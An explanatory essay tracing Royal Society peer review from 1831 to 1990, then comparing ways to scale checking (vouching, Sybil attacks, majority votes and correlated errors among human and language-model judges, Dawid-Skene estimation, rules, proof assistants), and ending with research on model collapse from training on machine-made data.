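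In 1831 the polymath William Whewell suggested a remedy based on French practice. Two Fellows of the Royal Society would read each paper and write a joint report, which the Society would publish. Whewell hoped the reports would start scientific debates and help to fill the Society's new periodical, the *Proceedings*. He and the mathematician John Lubbock reviewed the first paper, but they disagreed strongly and struggled to write a report both would sign. The Society soon gave up joint verdicts and stopped publishing the reports, but it kept asking referees for them, and they soon wrote separately and in confidence. The Society's archive has an unbroken run of written reports from 1832.

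The confidential report, one of the most familiar features of peer review, is left over from an open scheme that did not work. An advantage of separate reports over a joint one is that an editor can see when two experts disagree. But because the reports were confidential, the journal's readers could not see the disagreement, just as readers of the early *Transactions* had not seen the Fellows' objections to Newton.

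For the rest of the century the Society used referees mainly for the *Transactions*, whose long papers and engraved plates were expensive. Short papers in the *Proceedings* usually appeared without refereeing. In the 1890s, alarmed by printing costs, the Society began asking referees whether an author could manage with fewer pages or pictures. According to Baldwin, a referee in the 1840s or 1850s was supposed to give the paper a fair hearing and warn the editor of anything embarrassing, but not necessarily to judge whether the findings were true. Referees did point out errors of fact and logic when they noticed them, but their job also included protecting the Society's money and reputation.

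### Four times the papers, fewer Fellows

Fyfe, Squazzoni and colleagues (2020) measured what happened next by transcribing the Royal Society's handwritten registers for *Managing the Growth of Peer Review at the Royal Society Journals, 1865-1965*. Their dataset samples the century at five-year intervals and contains 6,665 manuscripts by 3,716 authors. It records how many referees read each manuscript and whether the Society published it.

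Submissions rose about fourfold between 1865 and 1935, or 2% a year, as new universities opened and governments and companies paid for more research. After 1890 the growth came largely from outsiders, who were soon sending in five times as many papers as before. Meanwhile the Society was shrinking. It had elected fewer people since 1847 because it wanted Fellows with real scientific achievements, and it now represented an elite rather than most of British science. Fyfe and colleagues report these changes in the people and the work:

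| | Late 19th century | 20th century |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows | about 650 (1860s) | about 450 (1930s) |
| Referees' reports a year | about 100 | about 400 (1930s) |
| Fellows who refereed in a given year | about 50 | about 140 (1930s) |
| Reports written by the busiest fifth of referees | 37% | 50% (mid-century) |

Reports and submissions both rose about fourfold, but at different times and for different reasons. In their book, Fyfe and colleagues put the number of reports at about 100 a year as late as 1910 and about 400 in 1930. Submissions grew much more slowly over those twenty years, but the Society had also started refereeing papers that it would once have accepted without a report. Before the First World War, 60 to 70% of the papers it published had no referee, compared with only about 20% by 1930, although nobody had formally changed the policy. Much of the extra work therefore came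 from a decision to check more carefully.

The work was also unevenly spread. In 1925, 99 of the 443 Fellows refereed at least one paper, and 51 of them wrote only one report. In the 1930s there were about 140 referees, so the busiest fifth was about 28 people. If they wrote half of the 400 reports, they averaged roughly seven each, and 6% of the Fellows supplied half of the Society's expert advice. Most papers in the *Proceedings* by then had only one referee, so a busy referee's mistaken idea about his subject could affect several papers a year, with no second referee to contradict him.

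Growth had already made it harder to know whom to ask. George Gabriel Stokes, secretary from 1854 to 1885, had chosen the referees largely on his own and seemed to know everyone in British science. His successors could not do this across so many specialised fields. In 1896 the Society set up sectional committees, one for each group of subjects, to recommend referees and advise on what to publish. Its president, Joseph Lister, said they would make judgements safer and faster. The chemist Henry Armstrong complained in 1902 that they had only made the process more complicated. In practice the committees rarely met, and their chairmen advised the secretaries individually. This helped the secretaries find the right experts, but those experts still needed time to review the papers.

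### Why were there so few rejections?

Throughout the century that Fyfe and colleagues studied, the Society left between 8.5% and 13.5% of submissions unpublished. Outright rejections must have been rarer, because this figure includes papers that authors withdrew and papers that the Society stored in its archive. After the Second World War, the rate was about half the average for physics and biology journals at the time. Fyfe and colleagues credit the communication rule, under which every paper came from an established researcher or someone an established researcher had vouched for, so most weak papers never reached the Society.

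This is plausible, but the rejection rate would also be low if the checking were too weak to screen anything out. The Society had other reasons to accept papers. It could print a paper in the *Proceedings* if it was not good enough for the *Transactions*, and it set no firm limit on the number of pages it published each year.

When the Society began sending most papers to referees, rejections stayed in the same narrow range. If Fellows had been vouching for many bad papers, rejections should have risen. This is rough evidence for Fyfe and colleagues' view, as long as the referees felt free to disagree with the Fellow who had sent the paper in.

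In 1936 the mathematician L. N. G. Filon, a Fellow of the Royal Society, suspected that referees hesitated to contradict a communicator with a reputation. The physicist Ernest Rutherford had communicated sixteen papers in 1935, and the Society published all of them. By then more than 80% of *Proceedings* papers had at least one referee, but only five of the fifteen that Rutherford communicated there did. Of the seven papers he communicated in 1921, the Society sent only one to a referee, and it was by his new son-in-law.

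Trusting Rutherford was not unreasonable, since many of these papers came from his own laboratory in Cambridge and he may well have understood them better than any referee. But a head of laboratory also wants his students to get jobs. This had begun to matter because, according to Filon's memorandum, part of which appears in the University of St Andrews' *1936*, universities increasingly demanded research from applicants, and the people making appointments often could not judge it except by where it had appeared. Filon feared "a spate of trivial papers" and blamed supervisors who had forgotten that communicating a paper was a duty as well as a privilege.

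This worry dated back to at least 1894, when the Society's treasurer, John Evans, wanted referees to examine every outsider's paper and the Council refused. In 1908 and again in 1925, some Fellows tried to make communicators sign a declaration that they had read and evaluated the papers they sent in, which suggests that not all of them were doing so.

Rejecting a paper by a well-known Fellow was possible, but it took a great deal of work. In the 1940s, the Indian physicist and Nobel laureate C. V. Raman submitted a paper that went to six referees over more than a year. A paper by an unknown author would probably not have had so many. The physics committee judged Raman's opinions in the paper scientifically unsound, but was nervous enough about the consequences to ask the Council to tell him.

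The communication rule probably kept out a good deal of weak work, but it worked less well when the person vouching was eminent or had something to gain. The 10% is not a measure of how good the papers were.

### Did labour fail first, or accuracy?

There is plenty of evidence that the Society ran short of referees. In 1902 the chairman of the mathematics committee assumed that one leading physicist was too busy to referee, then found that another was too. Cutting the time allowed from a month to two weeks made little difference. By 1950 the chemist N. K. Adam was writing, "For mercy's sake, don't send me any more papers to referee", and that more work like this would end his own research. Around then the register began to record Fellows who had declined.

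It is much harder to find out whether the checking became less accurate. The dataset shows how many people read a paper and what happened to it, but does not include the text of their reports or any later judgement of whether the paper was right. To measure accuracy, specialists would need to assess a sample of accepted and refused papers from each decade without knowing what the Society had decided. Even then it would be unclear what to count as a failure, because for most of this period the Society said it was not certifying facts.

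Referees made serious mistakes well before the workload grew. In 1845 they rejected a paper by John Waterston that anticipated James Clerk Maxwell's work on the kinetic theory of gases, which explains how gases behave by the motion of their molecules. The manuscript stayed in the archive until the physicist Lord Rayleigh found it and had it published in 1892. Rayleigh thought that anyone acting for a learned society would hesitate to print something of uncertain value, and that unknown authors should probably take speculative work elsewhere. He did not blame overwork. The case also suggests why false exclusions are so hard to count. Rayleigh could correct this one, 47 years later, only because the Society had kept the manuscript.

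Haste also seems to have made the checking shallower. In 1907, one referee read a paper with care but said he had not had time for "anything in the way of verification or checking". A printed form introduced in the 1890s left only small spaces for answers, and by the 1920s many favourable reports were a single phrase recommending publication in full. A short report can follow a careful reading, but it gives an editor very little information.

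So the first failure that anyone can document was a shortage of labour for checking. Accuracy probably suffered too, because a referee who has no time to check a calculation will miss some errors he would otherwise have caught, though these records don't show how many.

The Society's experience may also understate how much growth can affect checking. Its submissions levelled off after the 1930s, while the world's scientific output began to grow by about 8% a year, or almost fivefold in two decades. Much of the new work went to specialised and commercial journals, some of which had no regular referees. *Nature*, for example, relied largely on its editors' judgement until it made refereeing standard in 1973. Fyfe and colleagues therefore describe how one institution handled an increase that was moderate partly because other journals took the rest.

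### Referees and authors from outside

Refereeing spread to these other journals after the Second World War, at first because editors could not keep up with submissions. The editorial board of the American journal *Science* had read submissions itself, but in the 1950s its members complained that this was a poor use of their time and started sending papers to outside referees. Baldwin argues that refereeing later came to stand for sound science because of American politics, not editors' workload. Federal spending on research grew 25-fold between 1948 and 1953, and in the 1970s members of Congress attacked particular grants and demanded more control over them. Scientists defended their independence by insisting that only other scientists could judge research, and "peer review" became the usual name for this.

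The Royal Society had changed its own account by then. In 1957, about the time it stopped printing the notice, its assistant secretary told librarians that refereeing maintained the quality of what learned societies published. The Society had mainly extended to most papers a procedure it had first used for the expensive ones, without introducing a new test of whether results were true.

The Royal Society also needed more referees. Until the 1960s nearly all of them were Fellows, and nearly all Fellows were men, since the Society admitted its first women only in 1945. Reforms agreed in 1968 allowed editors to use referees from outside the fellowship, including people overseas, from January 1969. Moxham and Fyfe found that the motive was practical. The Fellows were overworked, and outsiders could supply expertise they lacked.

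The communication rule lasted until 1990, when the Society let authors submit papers directly. It wanted more submissions, especially from abroad, where its journals had missed much of the growth since 1950. According to the University of St Andrews' *How many copies of Transactions circulated out-of-commerce?*, a committee in 1987 and 1988 also considered the Council's fear that broad journals would lose income as the market turned to specialist ones. The Committee of Papers closed after 238 years, and individual editors took charge of the journals. In 2009, the US National Academy of Sciences decided to end a similar privilege at its journal to stop members from using it to get around peer review.

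These changes gave the Royal Society far more potential referees and authors than it could have found among 450 Fellows. They also removed much of what editors had used to decide whom to believe. Stokes had known most of the people who wrote, vouched for and refereed the papers, and many of them had met at the Society on Thursdays. After 1990, an editor could receive a paper from one stranger and send it to another for advice.

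## How can checking grow beyond people who know each other?

An editor who doesn't know an author can look for other reasons to trust the work. The editor might rely on a chain of people who each know the next, or collect separate opinions from several advisers and count them. With enough past opinions, a statistician can estimate which advisers are usually right. The editor could also apply a fixed rule that leaves little to judgement or, for a few kinds of claim, have a computer check every step. These methods can work for a community too large to meet in one room, but each depends on an assumption that can fail without anyone noticing.

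### Chains of overlapping expertise

In *The Republic of Science* (1962), the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi asked how scientists can share an opinion about what is sound when each understands only a tiny part of science. He answered that their knowledge overlaps. A scientist can judge only a small area properly, but this usually includes parts of the neighbouring fields. An astronomer may be unable to assess a medical paper but can assess some physics, a physicist can assess some chemistry, and so on through biochemistry to medicine. Scientists endorse distant work "at second hand", by trusting neighbours who trust their own neighbours, so no central authority has to certify the result.

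Under the Royal Society's communication rule, a Fellow vouched for an outsider's paper, forming a chain with one link. Longer chains reach further but are less reliable. If each endorsement is sound 95% of the time and they fail independently, all five endorsements in a five-link chain will be sound only 0.95⁵, or 77%, of the time. To raise that to 95%, each endorsement would have to be about 99% reliable. If any link fails, anyone relying on that chain loses their reason to believe the claim at the far end, though the claim may still be true.

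Polanyi was describing a network, which is sturdier than a single chain. If three five-link chains have no people in common, the chance that all three are broken is only about 1%. But if the chains lead to different verdicts, somebody still has to decide which to believe.

Such a network also tends to favour what its members already think. In June 1947 the Royal Society's *Proceedings* printed experiments by Lord Rayleigh, the son of the physicist who had rescued Waterston's paper. The experiments seemed to show hydrogen atoms passing surprisingly large amounts of energy to a metal wire. The physicists Polanyi asked could find nothing wrong with them, but none believed the result or thought the experiments worth repeating. Polanyi concluded that the physicists had missed nothing by ignoring the result. He accepted that scientific opinion would sometimes suppress original work, but thought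 journals had to take that risk or cranks would swamp them. He may have been right, but one correct guess is little evidence of how often physicists guess correctly.

### Inventing the people who vouch

A chain of vouching also assumes that the people in it exist and are all different. *The Sybil Attack*, by the Microsoft researcher John Douceur, examines what happens when one participant can pose as many. The paper is about networks of computers that store files or do calculations for one another, but much of its argument applies to any group that admits strangers without a central register.

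Suppose a community admits anyone three members vouch for. Three dishonest members can admit any number of invented members, who can then vouch for others too. Requiring ten vouchers helps only until there are ten dishonest members, and a larger community will probably have more of them. Honest members can also admit false identities if they don't compare whom they have vouched for. In a community with 300 honest members, one person could approach a hundred separate groups of three under a hundred different names and pass a genuine test each time.

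Douceur showed that a community with no trusted authority to certify identities needs strict conditions to prevent one person from posing as many. Nobody can have much more time, money or computing power than anyone else, everybody must test all the newcomers at the same moment, and each newcomer must be vouched for by more people than there are dishonest participants. He considered these conditions unrealistic for a large system.

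A later proposal, *SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2008), relies on the fact that inventing people is easier than befriending real ones. It uses a map in which a line joins two people who know and trust each other, such as colleagues or relatives. An attacker can add thousands of invented people to the map, but only a few lines will connect them to honest members, because the attacker has to fool a real person to get each one. To decide whether to accept a stranger, a member follows long paths from friend to friend and checks whether they cross similar paths that start from the stranger. The invented people's paths can reach honest members only through those few lines, where they merge, and the member accepts only a limited number of people from each merged path.

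This limits the damage but does not prevent it. Each line can let in at most as many false identities as there are steps in a path, which was about 2,000 in simulations of a network of a million people. So an attacker who fools one honest person might still get in as about 2,000 people. The method also assumes that a path from friend to friend soon reaches every part of the network. *A Survey on Privacy and Security in Online Social Networks* (2015) cites a study that found that this is not true of many networks, especially those in which a link represents the strong trust that the method needs.

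Yu and colleagues accept that an authority that checks passports or charges a fee would be simpler, but point out that it may be hard to find one that everybody trusts, and that asking for payment or sensitive information may drive people away. Judging accounts by past behaviour is not enough either, since an attacker can behave well for a while and then exploit the trust. Online communities that now use vouching face the same choice. Even a perfect register would establish only that each contributor is one real person, who may still be dishonest or know nothing about the subject.

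### Asking several people separately

A community can have several people check the same item and accept the majority's answer, instead of deciding whom to trust. The French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet worked out in 1785 when this should succeed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), he considered a question with two possible answers. He assumed that all voters have the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that whether one voter is right has no bearing on whether another is. Under these assumptions, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its probability of being right approaches certainty.

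Take five checkers who are each right 80% of the time. The chance that at least three of them are right is

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94,

where the terms are the chances of exactly three, four and five correct answers. Five mediocre checks are therefore as good as one 94% check, though they cost five times as much as one mediocre check.

Now suppose that half the time all five copy their answer from the same website, which is also right 80% of the time. The majority is then right 0.5 × 0.94 + 0.5 × 0.80, or 87%, of the time. Even an unlimited number of checkers would raise this only to 90%.

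Copying also makes agreement much less informative. In this example, a unanimous answer from the five checkers is wrong about 0.1% of the time if they work independently, and 15% of the time if they copy half the time. With that much copying, a split vote is more reliable than a unanimous one. The majority in a split vote is right 91% of the time, because any disagreement shows that the checkers were not copying.

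People can also make the same mistake without copying one another. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but they may have had the same training or seen the same evidence, like the summaries that the Royal Society's Committee of Papers voted on. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that sharing evidence breaks Condorcet's independence assumption, and that this arguably happens in every courtroom. If the evidence is misleading, a larger jury will be misled too.

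One way to restore independence is to consider the misleading cases separately. On medical questions for which most textbooks give an outdated dose conversion, for example, the checkers' remaining errors may well be independent, but each checker is more likely to be wrong than right, which breaks Condorcet's other assumption. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of five is right only 32% of the time, so asking more people makes the majority less likely to be right.

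### How many checkers is a panel really worth?

Statisticians can express the loss from shared errors as an effective number of checkers:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r),

where n is the actual number and r is the average correlation between two checkers' errors. The correlation is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same ones. With a correlation of 0.39, nine checkers are worth 2.2 independent ones, and no panel, however large, would be worth more than 2.6.

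People increasingly use panels of language models to check data. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven developers. The models had to say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The panel was right on 72% of 1,000 items, whereas independent voters with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%. The models were unanimous on 319 items, and 9% of those answers were wrong. Choosing models from different companies did not help much, since in each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the two models came from different companies.

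Kohli also estimated that ten human annotators were equivalent to four to six independent ones, depending on the task. People seem to be more independent than models, but this comparison favours them because it treated the majority's answer as the right one, so a mistake that most of them shared would have counted as correct.

Newer models are more accurate but not more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three leading models from different companies on choosing the better of two replies. The models were right 91 to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. A mixed panel of eleven stronger and weaker models was equivalent to 3.8, but its majority vote was right slightly less often than the three leading models' majority vote (91.5% against 93.3%). Independent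 checkers are therefore useful only if they are also reasonably accurate.

Ignoring shared errors can also change a study's conclusion. If ten judges compare the same 100 pairs of replies, their votes on each pair can share errors, so the 1,000 votes can amount to fewer than 1,000 separate pieces of evidence. Hossain and colleagues found that, in up to 28% of their comparisons, a test that treated every vote as separate showed a statistically significant difference when a test that counted each pair once did not.

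Scientists face a similar problem. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (Duede and Evans, 2024) argues that scientists who work closely together become more certain of their results while their agreement becomes weaker evidence. To trust a colleague's result, a scientist has to understand the methods or know the colleague's reputation. But people who share methods, data and collaborators also share mistakes, so they will confirm one another's findings more often, true or not. One of the paper's examples is Louis Pasteur's anthrax vaccine, as described by the sociologist Bruno Latour. Only farms that could stay as clean as a laboratory counted as demonstrations, so Pasteur was partly reproducing his laboratory's conditions along with his result.

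Duede and Evans argue mainly from examples, though they cite a 2019 study by Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans, which found that centralised scientific communities are less likely to produce replicable results. They want funders to make sure groups with different methods assess important findings. This seems sensible, but by their own argument such groups will find it harder to understand and trust one another.

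### Estimating who is reliable from who agrees

A majority vote gives a careless checker as much influence as a careful one. Someone who already knew the right answers could easily measure each checker's accuracy and give the better ones more weight. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate accuracy when nobody knows the right answers. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) describes the original data, in which anaesthetists read forms about 45 patients and used a four-point scale to rate each patient's health before an operation.

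*DAiSEE* (2016) presents video clips that annotators rated for boredom, confusion and similar states, and describes the method step by step. The method estimates the right label for each clip from the annotators' answers, then calculates how often each annotator departed from those estimates. Next it recalculates the labels using these error rates, and it repeats the last two steps until it reaches a stopping point.

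Suppose five checkers answer yes or no to eight questions:

| Question | A | B | C | D | E | Majority | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | no | no | yes | no | no | no | no |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | no | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 6 | no | no | no | no | yes | no | no |
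| 7 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 8 | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | yes |

A and B each agree with the majority on seven questions out of eight, so the estimated odds that either is right are 7 to 1. C, D and E each agree on six, which gives odds of 3 to 1. On question 8, A and B answered yes and the other three answered no. If yes and no were equally likely to begin with, multiplying the odds gives 7 × 7 = 49 for yes and 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 for no. Yes is therefore more likely, with a probability of 49 ÷ 76, or 64%, even though most checkers said no. On the next round, A and B agree with all eight answers and the others with only five, so the gap between the two groups' estimated odds widens.

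The full method keeps these probabilities instead of picking a winner at each round. It also gives each checker a separate error rate for each true answer, which is useful if, say, a radiologist rarely misses a fracture but often reports one that isn't there. The probability that the true answer is k is proportional to

(how common k is) × (the chance that A would give A's answer if k were true) × (the same for B) × …

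and so on for every checker. With few questions, the method can produce implausible estimates, such as the perfect scores that A and B now have. Pullin and colleagues reduce this problem by starting from a weak assumption that each checker is right about 60% of the time.

Multiplying the chances together is correct only if the checkers' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this the method's key assumption. Suppose A and B are right about everything, as before, and C, D and E still make three mistakes each, but now on the same three questions, because they learned from the same faulty manual. They outvote A and B all three times. In the first round C, D and E get perfect scores and A and B get five out of eight. Later rounds reinforce this, so the method ends with three wrong answers and rates the two reliable checkers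 below the unreliable ones. Nobody could detect the mistake from the answers alone, because the table would look the same if A and B had been the ones who shared the errors.

Tests of the method are consistent with this. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation in which each item had three annotators, whose errors depended on the true answer. Dawid and Skene's method recovered 88.1% of the labels, compared with 79.4% for majority voting. Kohli tested the method with nine real language models, whose errors were strongly correlated, and found it slightly worse than majority voting on one task (70.7% against 72.0%) and about level or less than a point better on three others.

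The natural remedy is to include some questions with known answers. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small trusted set to measure accuracy and find shared mistakes. But somebody has to vet the trusted set first. Torrance (1994), in a master's thesis, warned that comparing observers with an imperfect standard gives biased error rates. For example, if the standard is a senior doctor's diagnosis, a junior doctor who correctly disagrees will appear wrong.

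### Rules and numbers instead of judgement

Outsiders may have no reason to trust any of the people who do the checking. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter asked why governments and professions so often replace expert judgement with published rules and calculations. He thought they did so mainly in response to distrust, rather than because numbers are more accurate. Experts usually prefer their own judgement while their authority is secure, and adopt strict rules when outsiders are strong enough to challenge them.

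British actuaries in the 1850s told a parliamentary committee that no fixed formula could show whether an insurance company was sound, and that the public should rely on men of experience and good character. The Royal Society had earlier made a similar case for trusting gentlemen. The US Army Corps of Engineers had more trouble getting people to take its word. A 1936 law required the benefits of federal flood-control projects to exceed their costs, and railways, electricity companies and rival agencies all had reasons to dispute the Corps's figures. Over the following decades, officials wrote increasingly detailed rules about which benefits to count and how to value them.

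A rule like this is useful because a stranger can apply it or audit it. For example, an auditor with no medical training could count signatures to confirm what percentage of the items in *MedPRMBench* a second physician had reviewed, but would not learn how carefully that physician had read them. Trusting the percentage means assuming that physicians who sign have usually read carefully, and that nobody signs just to raise it.

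That assumption becomes less safe when people benefit from a good number. Duede and Evans cite Goodhart's law and Campbell's law, two versions of the idea that a measure becomes less informative once people are rewarded for it. They write that such incentives drive the correlation between the measure and quality "to zero". This seems too strong, since exam marks still carry some information even though students study for the test, but incentives can still make a measure misleading. If a company pays annotators only for answers that match the majority, an annotator who spots an unusual case will lose money by reporting it, so the agreement rate may rise while the data get worse.

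Rules still require somebody to judge what to count, but they let other people see that decision and object to it. The Corps's critics could argue about how to value a flooded field, which was easier than challenging an engineer's experience.

### Having a machine check every step

In mathematics, the rules can be exact enough for a machine to check a whole proof. A proof assistant is a program that lets people write definitions, statements and proofs in a fully explicit formal language. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft Research in 2013, is one of the most widely used.

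To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for instance, a user might first define an even number as one that equals k + k for some whole number k. If a = m + m and b = n + n, the user can then give m + n as the k for a + b. Lean turns this argument into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each one follows from the definitions, the axioms or earlier results. Much larger programs help users find proofs, but nobody has to trust them, because the kernel will reject a faulty proof whether it came from a professor, a student or a language model.

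This is most valuable when a proof is too long for referees. In 1998 the mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack equal spheres. The proof relied on extensive computer calculations. After several years, the referees said they were 99% certain it was correct but could not check all of it. Hales then led a project to write out the whole proof for two other proof assistants, HOL Light and Isabelle. The project took more than a decade and finished in 2014.

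The kernel cannot check that a formal statement means what its author intended. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 3 − 5 + 5 equals 5. This convention is convenient and consistent, but it can change the meaning of a statement that looks familiar. A statement can also include conditions that nothing satisfies. Almost any claim about numbers greater than 5 and less than 3 has an easy, correct proof, but the result is worthless.

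People therefore have to read the final statement and the definitions behind it, which are usually much shorter than the proof. In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for a formal check of a difficult theorem because he wanted to be sure it was correct. The team that completed the check in Lean in 2022 also included examples to show that its definitions behaved as mathematicians would expect. Readers must also trust the kernel and the axioms, but they can have Lean list the axioms a proof uses and can run the proof through a separately written checker.

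Most data cannot be checked in this way. A programmer can state formally what it means to sort a list and prove that a program does it, but no formal proof can establish that a patient had a fever. A computer can redo the sum for the 87-year-old man in MedCalc-Bench, but checking that the creatinine value came from the right day requires the hospital record.

The costs and strengths of these methods vary with the material, so any comparison is rough:

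| Method | Cost per item | Resistance to deception | Range of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vouching and overlapping expertise | Low, because one decision can cover all of a person's work | Weak against invented members unless something else establishes who people are | Almost any subject |
| Several separate checks | High, since five checks cost five times as much as one | Good against a few dishonest checkers, poor if most share a source or one person controls most of the votes | Questions with a right answer that several people can judge |
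| Estimating reliability from agreement | High, since it still needs several checks for many of the items | Good against careless or hostile individuals, poor against a coordinated group | Large sets of similar items with a fixed list of possible answers |
| Rules and numbers | Low once somebody has written the rule, apart from audits | Weak when people gain by raising the number | Anything that people can count or record |
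| Proof assistants | High to write a proof, very low to recheck it | Very strong for the proof, but no protection against a misleading statement | Mathematics, software and other claims that people can state formally |

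## What does machine-made data do to a model trained on it?

All of these checks take time or money, and a language model can write text far faster than anyone can check it. How much checking is worthwhile depends partly on what happens to a model trained on unchecked machine-made data. The most studied danger is model collapse, which begins with the loss of rare cases. A very simple model shows that it can happen even when nobody makes a mistake.

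A bell curve has two settings, the mean and the variance, which measures spread and is the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose a statistician fits a bell curve to 100 real measurements, throws them away, draws 100 new numbers at random from the fitted curve, fits a second curve to those, and keeps going. A sample's own mean lies in the middle of that sample, so the points are slightly closer to it than to the true mean, and the fitted variance tends to come out too small. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, give the size of the shortfall. For n points, the fitted variance averages (n − 1) ÷ n of the true one. With 100 points that is a factor of 0.99 a round, so after 100 rounds the expected variance, as a share of the original, is

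0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

The 37% is an average over many repetitions, and a few runs with unusually high variance pull it up. In a typical run the variance falls to about 13%. Rare values disappear faster than the variance shrinks. In the original curve, about one value in 370 lies more than three standard deviations from the mean (the standard deviation is the square root of the variance). Once the variance is down to 37%, only about one in 1.4 million lies that far out, assuming the mean hasn't moved. But the mean does drift, because each fit carries over the errors of the one before. After 100 rounds it is typically about 0.8 of an original standard deviation from its true value.

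Statisticians often correct the shortfall by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, which keeps the expected variance constant. But Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, proved that even then the variance in any single run goes to zero if the rounds continue forever. This happens because gains and losses compound, so a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves the variance 1% below where it started.

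### The experiment that raised the alarm

*Nature* published that paper in July 2024, and it made model collapse widely known. Shumailov and colleagues started with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta already trained on a large body of text, and trained it further on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) and had the model continue each block with 64 more. They then trained the next model on these continuations, which formed a dataset as large as the original. They continued for nine generations and ran the experiment five times.

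They measured the damage by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next words a model chooses between when it reads real text, so lower is better. Training on the real articles had brought perplexity down from 115 to 34. In later generations, which saw none of the real articles, it rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original data, it rose only slightly.

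Later models also wrote more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, and more that the first model would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth model continued it with a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

Some features of the experiment probably made the decline faster. In the main test, each generation learned only from its predecessor's output. The models also wrote by beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so leaves out unusual ones every time. OPT-125m is also tiny by current standards. Shumailov and colleagues say they could easily show the same effect in larger models trained from scratch, but chose not to because of the carbon emissions.

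### Keeping the old data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested what happens when the earlier data is kept. They trained a series of small language models from scratch, with 9 million to 125 million adjustable numbers each, on a set of simple children's stories called TinyStories. After each round, the latest model wrote a new set of stories as large as the original. The models' errors on test stories increased from round to round when the researchers replaced the old stories with the new ones, but stayed level or fell when they added the new stories to everything they already had.

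The second version also gave later models more training data, which might have explained the difference. So they ran a further test in which new stories replaced the old ones but the set grew just as fast. The models still got worse, though more slowly, which suggests that the original stories mattered and not just the amount of data.

They explain the result with a chain of simple linear models, each fitted to the noisy output of the one before. If new data replace old, every round adds the same amount of error, and after 100 rounds there is 100 times as much as after the first. If the data accumulate, the tenth batch is only a tenth of the collection, and its contribution to the squared error is a hundredth of the first batch's. The total is then proportional to

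1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …,

which never exceeds 1.65, however many rounds there are. The bell curve behaves in much the same way. Turgeman and Tirer prove that if the statistician keeps every point, real and generated, the expected variance never falls below 1 − 2/n of the original. For 100 points that is 98%, compared with 37% after 100 rounds of replacement.

The experiments are less reassuring. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the test with a model that generates pictures of faces, its errors still rose when all the data were kept, though much more slowly than when new data replaced the old. The later pictures still varied in major features such as gender but no longer seemed to include glasses and accessories. An average error can hide this kind of loss. Also, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written TinyStories, so the "real" data in the language experiments were themselves machine-made.

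### Which setting is closer to practice?

Researchers at Meta and New York University soon argued that mixing in real data was not enough. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, studied a model that learns to predict a number from several features. When it trains on a large mixture of real and synthetic examples, its error is approximately

σ² × d ÷ n + p² × c²,

where σ² is the noise in the data, d the number of features, n the number of examples, p the synthetic share, and c² a measure of how far the synthetic examples follow the wrong rule. Collecting more data shrinks the first term but does nothing to the second. The model therefore stops improving at some point unless p falls towards zero, and Dohmatob and colleagues warn that a synthetic share of 1% can be enough.

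If σ² and c² both equal 1, the second term adds 0.01 to the error when the synthetic share is 10%. That is more than ordinary noise adds once there are more than 100 examples per feature. At a share of 1%, the term adds only 0.0001, and the model needs more than 10,000 examples per feature before that exceeds the noise. A little bad synthetic data therefore limits how far the error can fall, but the limit may be so low that a developer would hardly notice it. Dohmatob and colleagues also trained GPT-2, an older language model, on mixtures of original and synthetic stories. Moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed its improvement. They expected the improvement to level off eventually but did not observe this.

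They define synthetic data unusually broadly, as any training data that differ systematically from the data on which the model will be judged. A batch of answers from physicians who all used an outdated dose conversion would therefore count as synthetic. The same mathematics applies to consistent mistakes whether a machine or a person makes them, which is a good reason not to treat human authorship as a guarantee.

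This result doesn't really contradict the one on accumulation. Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether errors grow without limit over many rounds, while Dohmatob and colleagues asked whether more data keep reducing them. An error that settles at a mediocre level has stopped growing, but more data no longer reduce it. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found such confusion throughout the field. They read 28 papers and counted eight definitions of model collapse, including any increase in error, an unlimited increase, the loss of all variety and the loss of rare cases only. In one experiment, a face generator's error doubled within five rounds and then stopped rising. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse.

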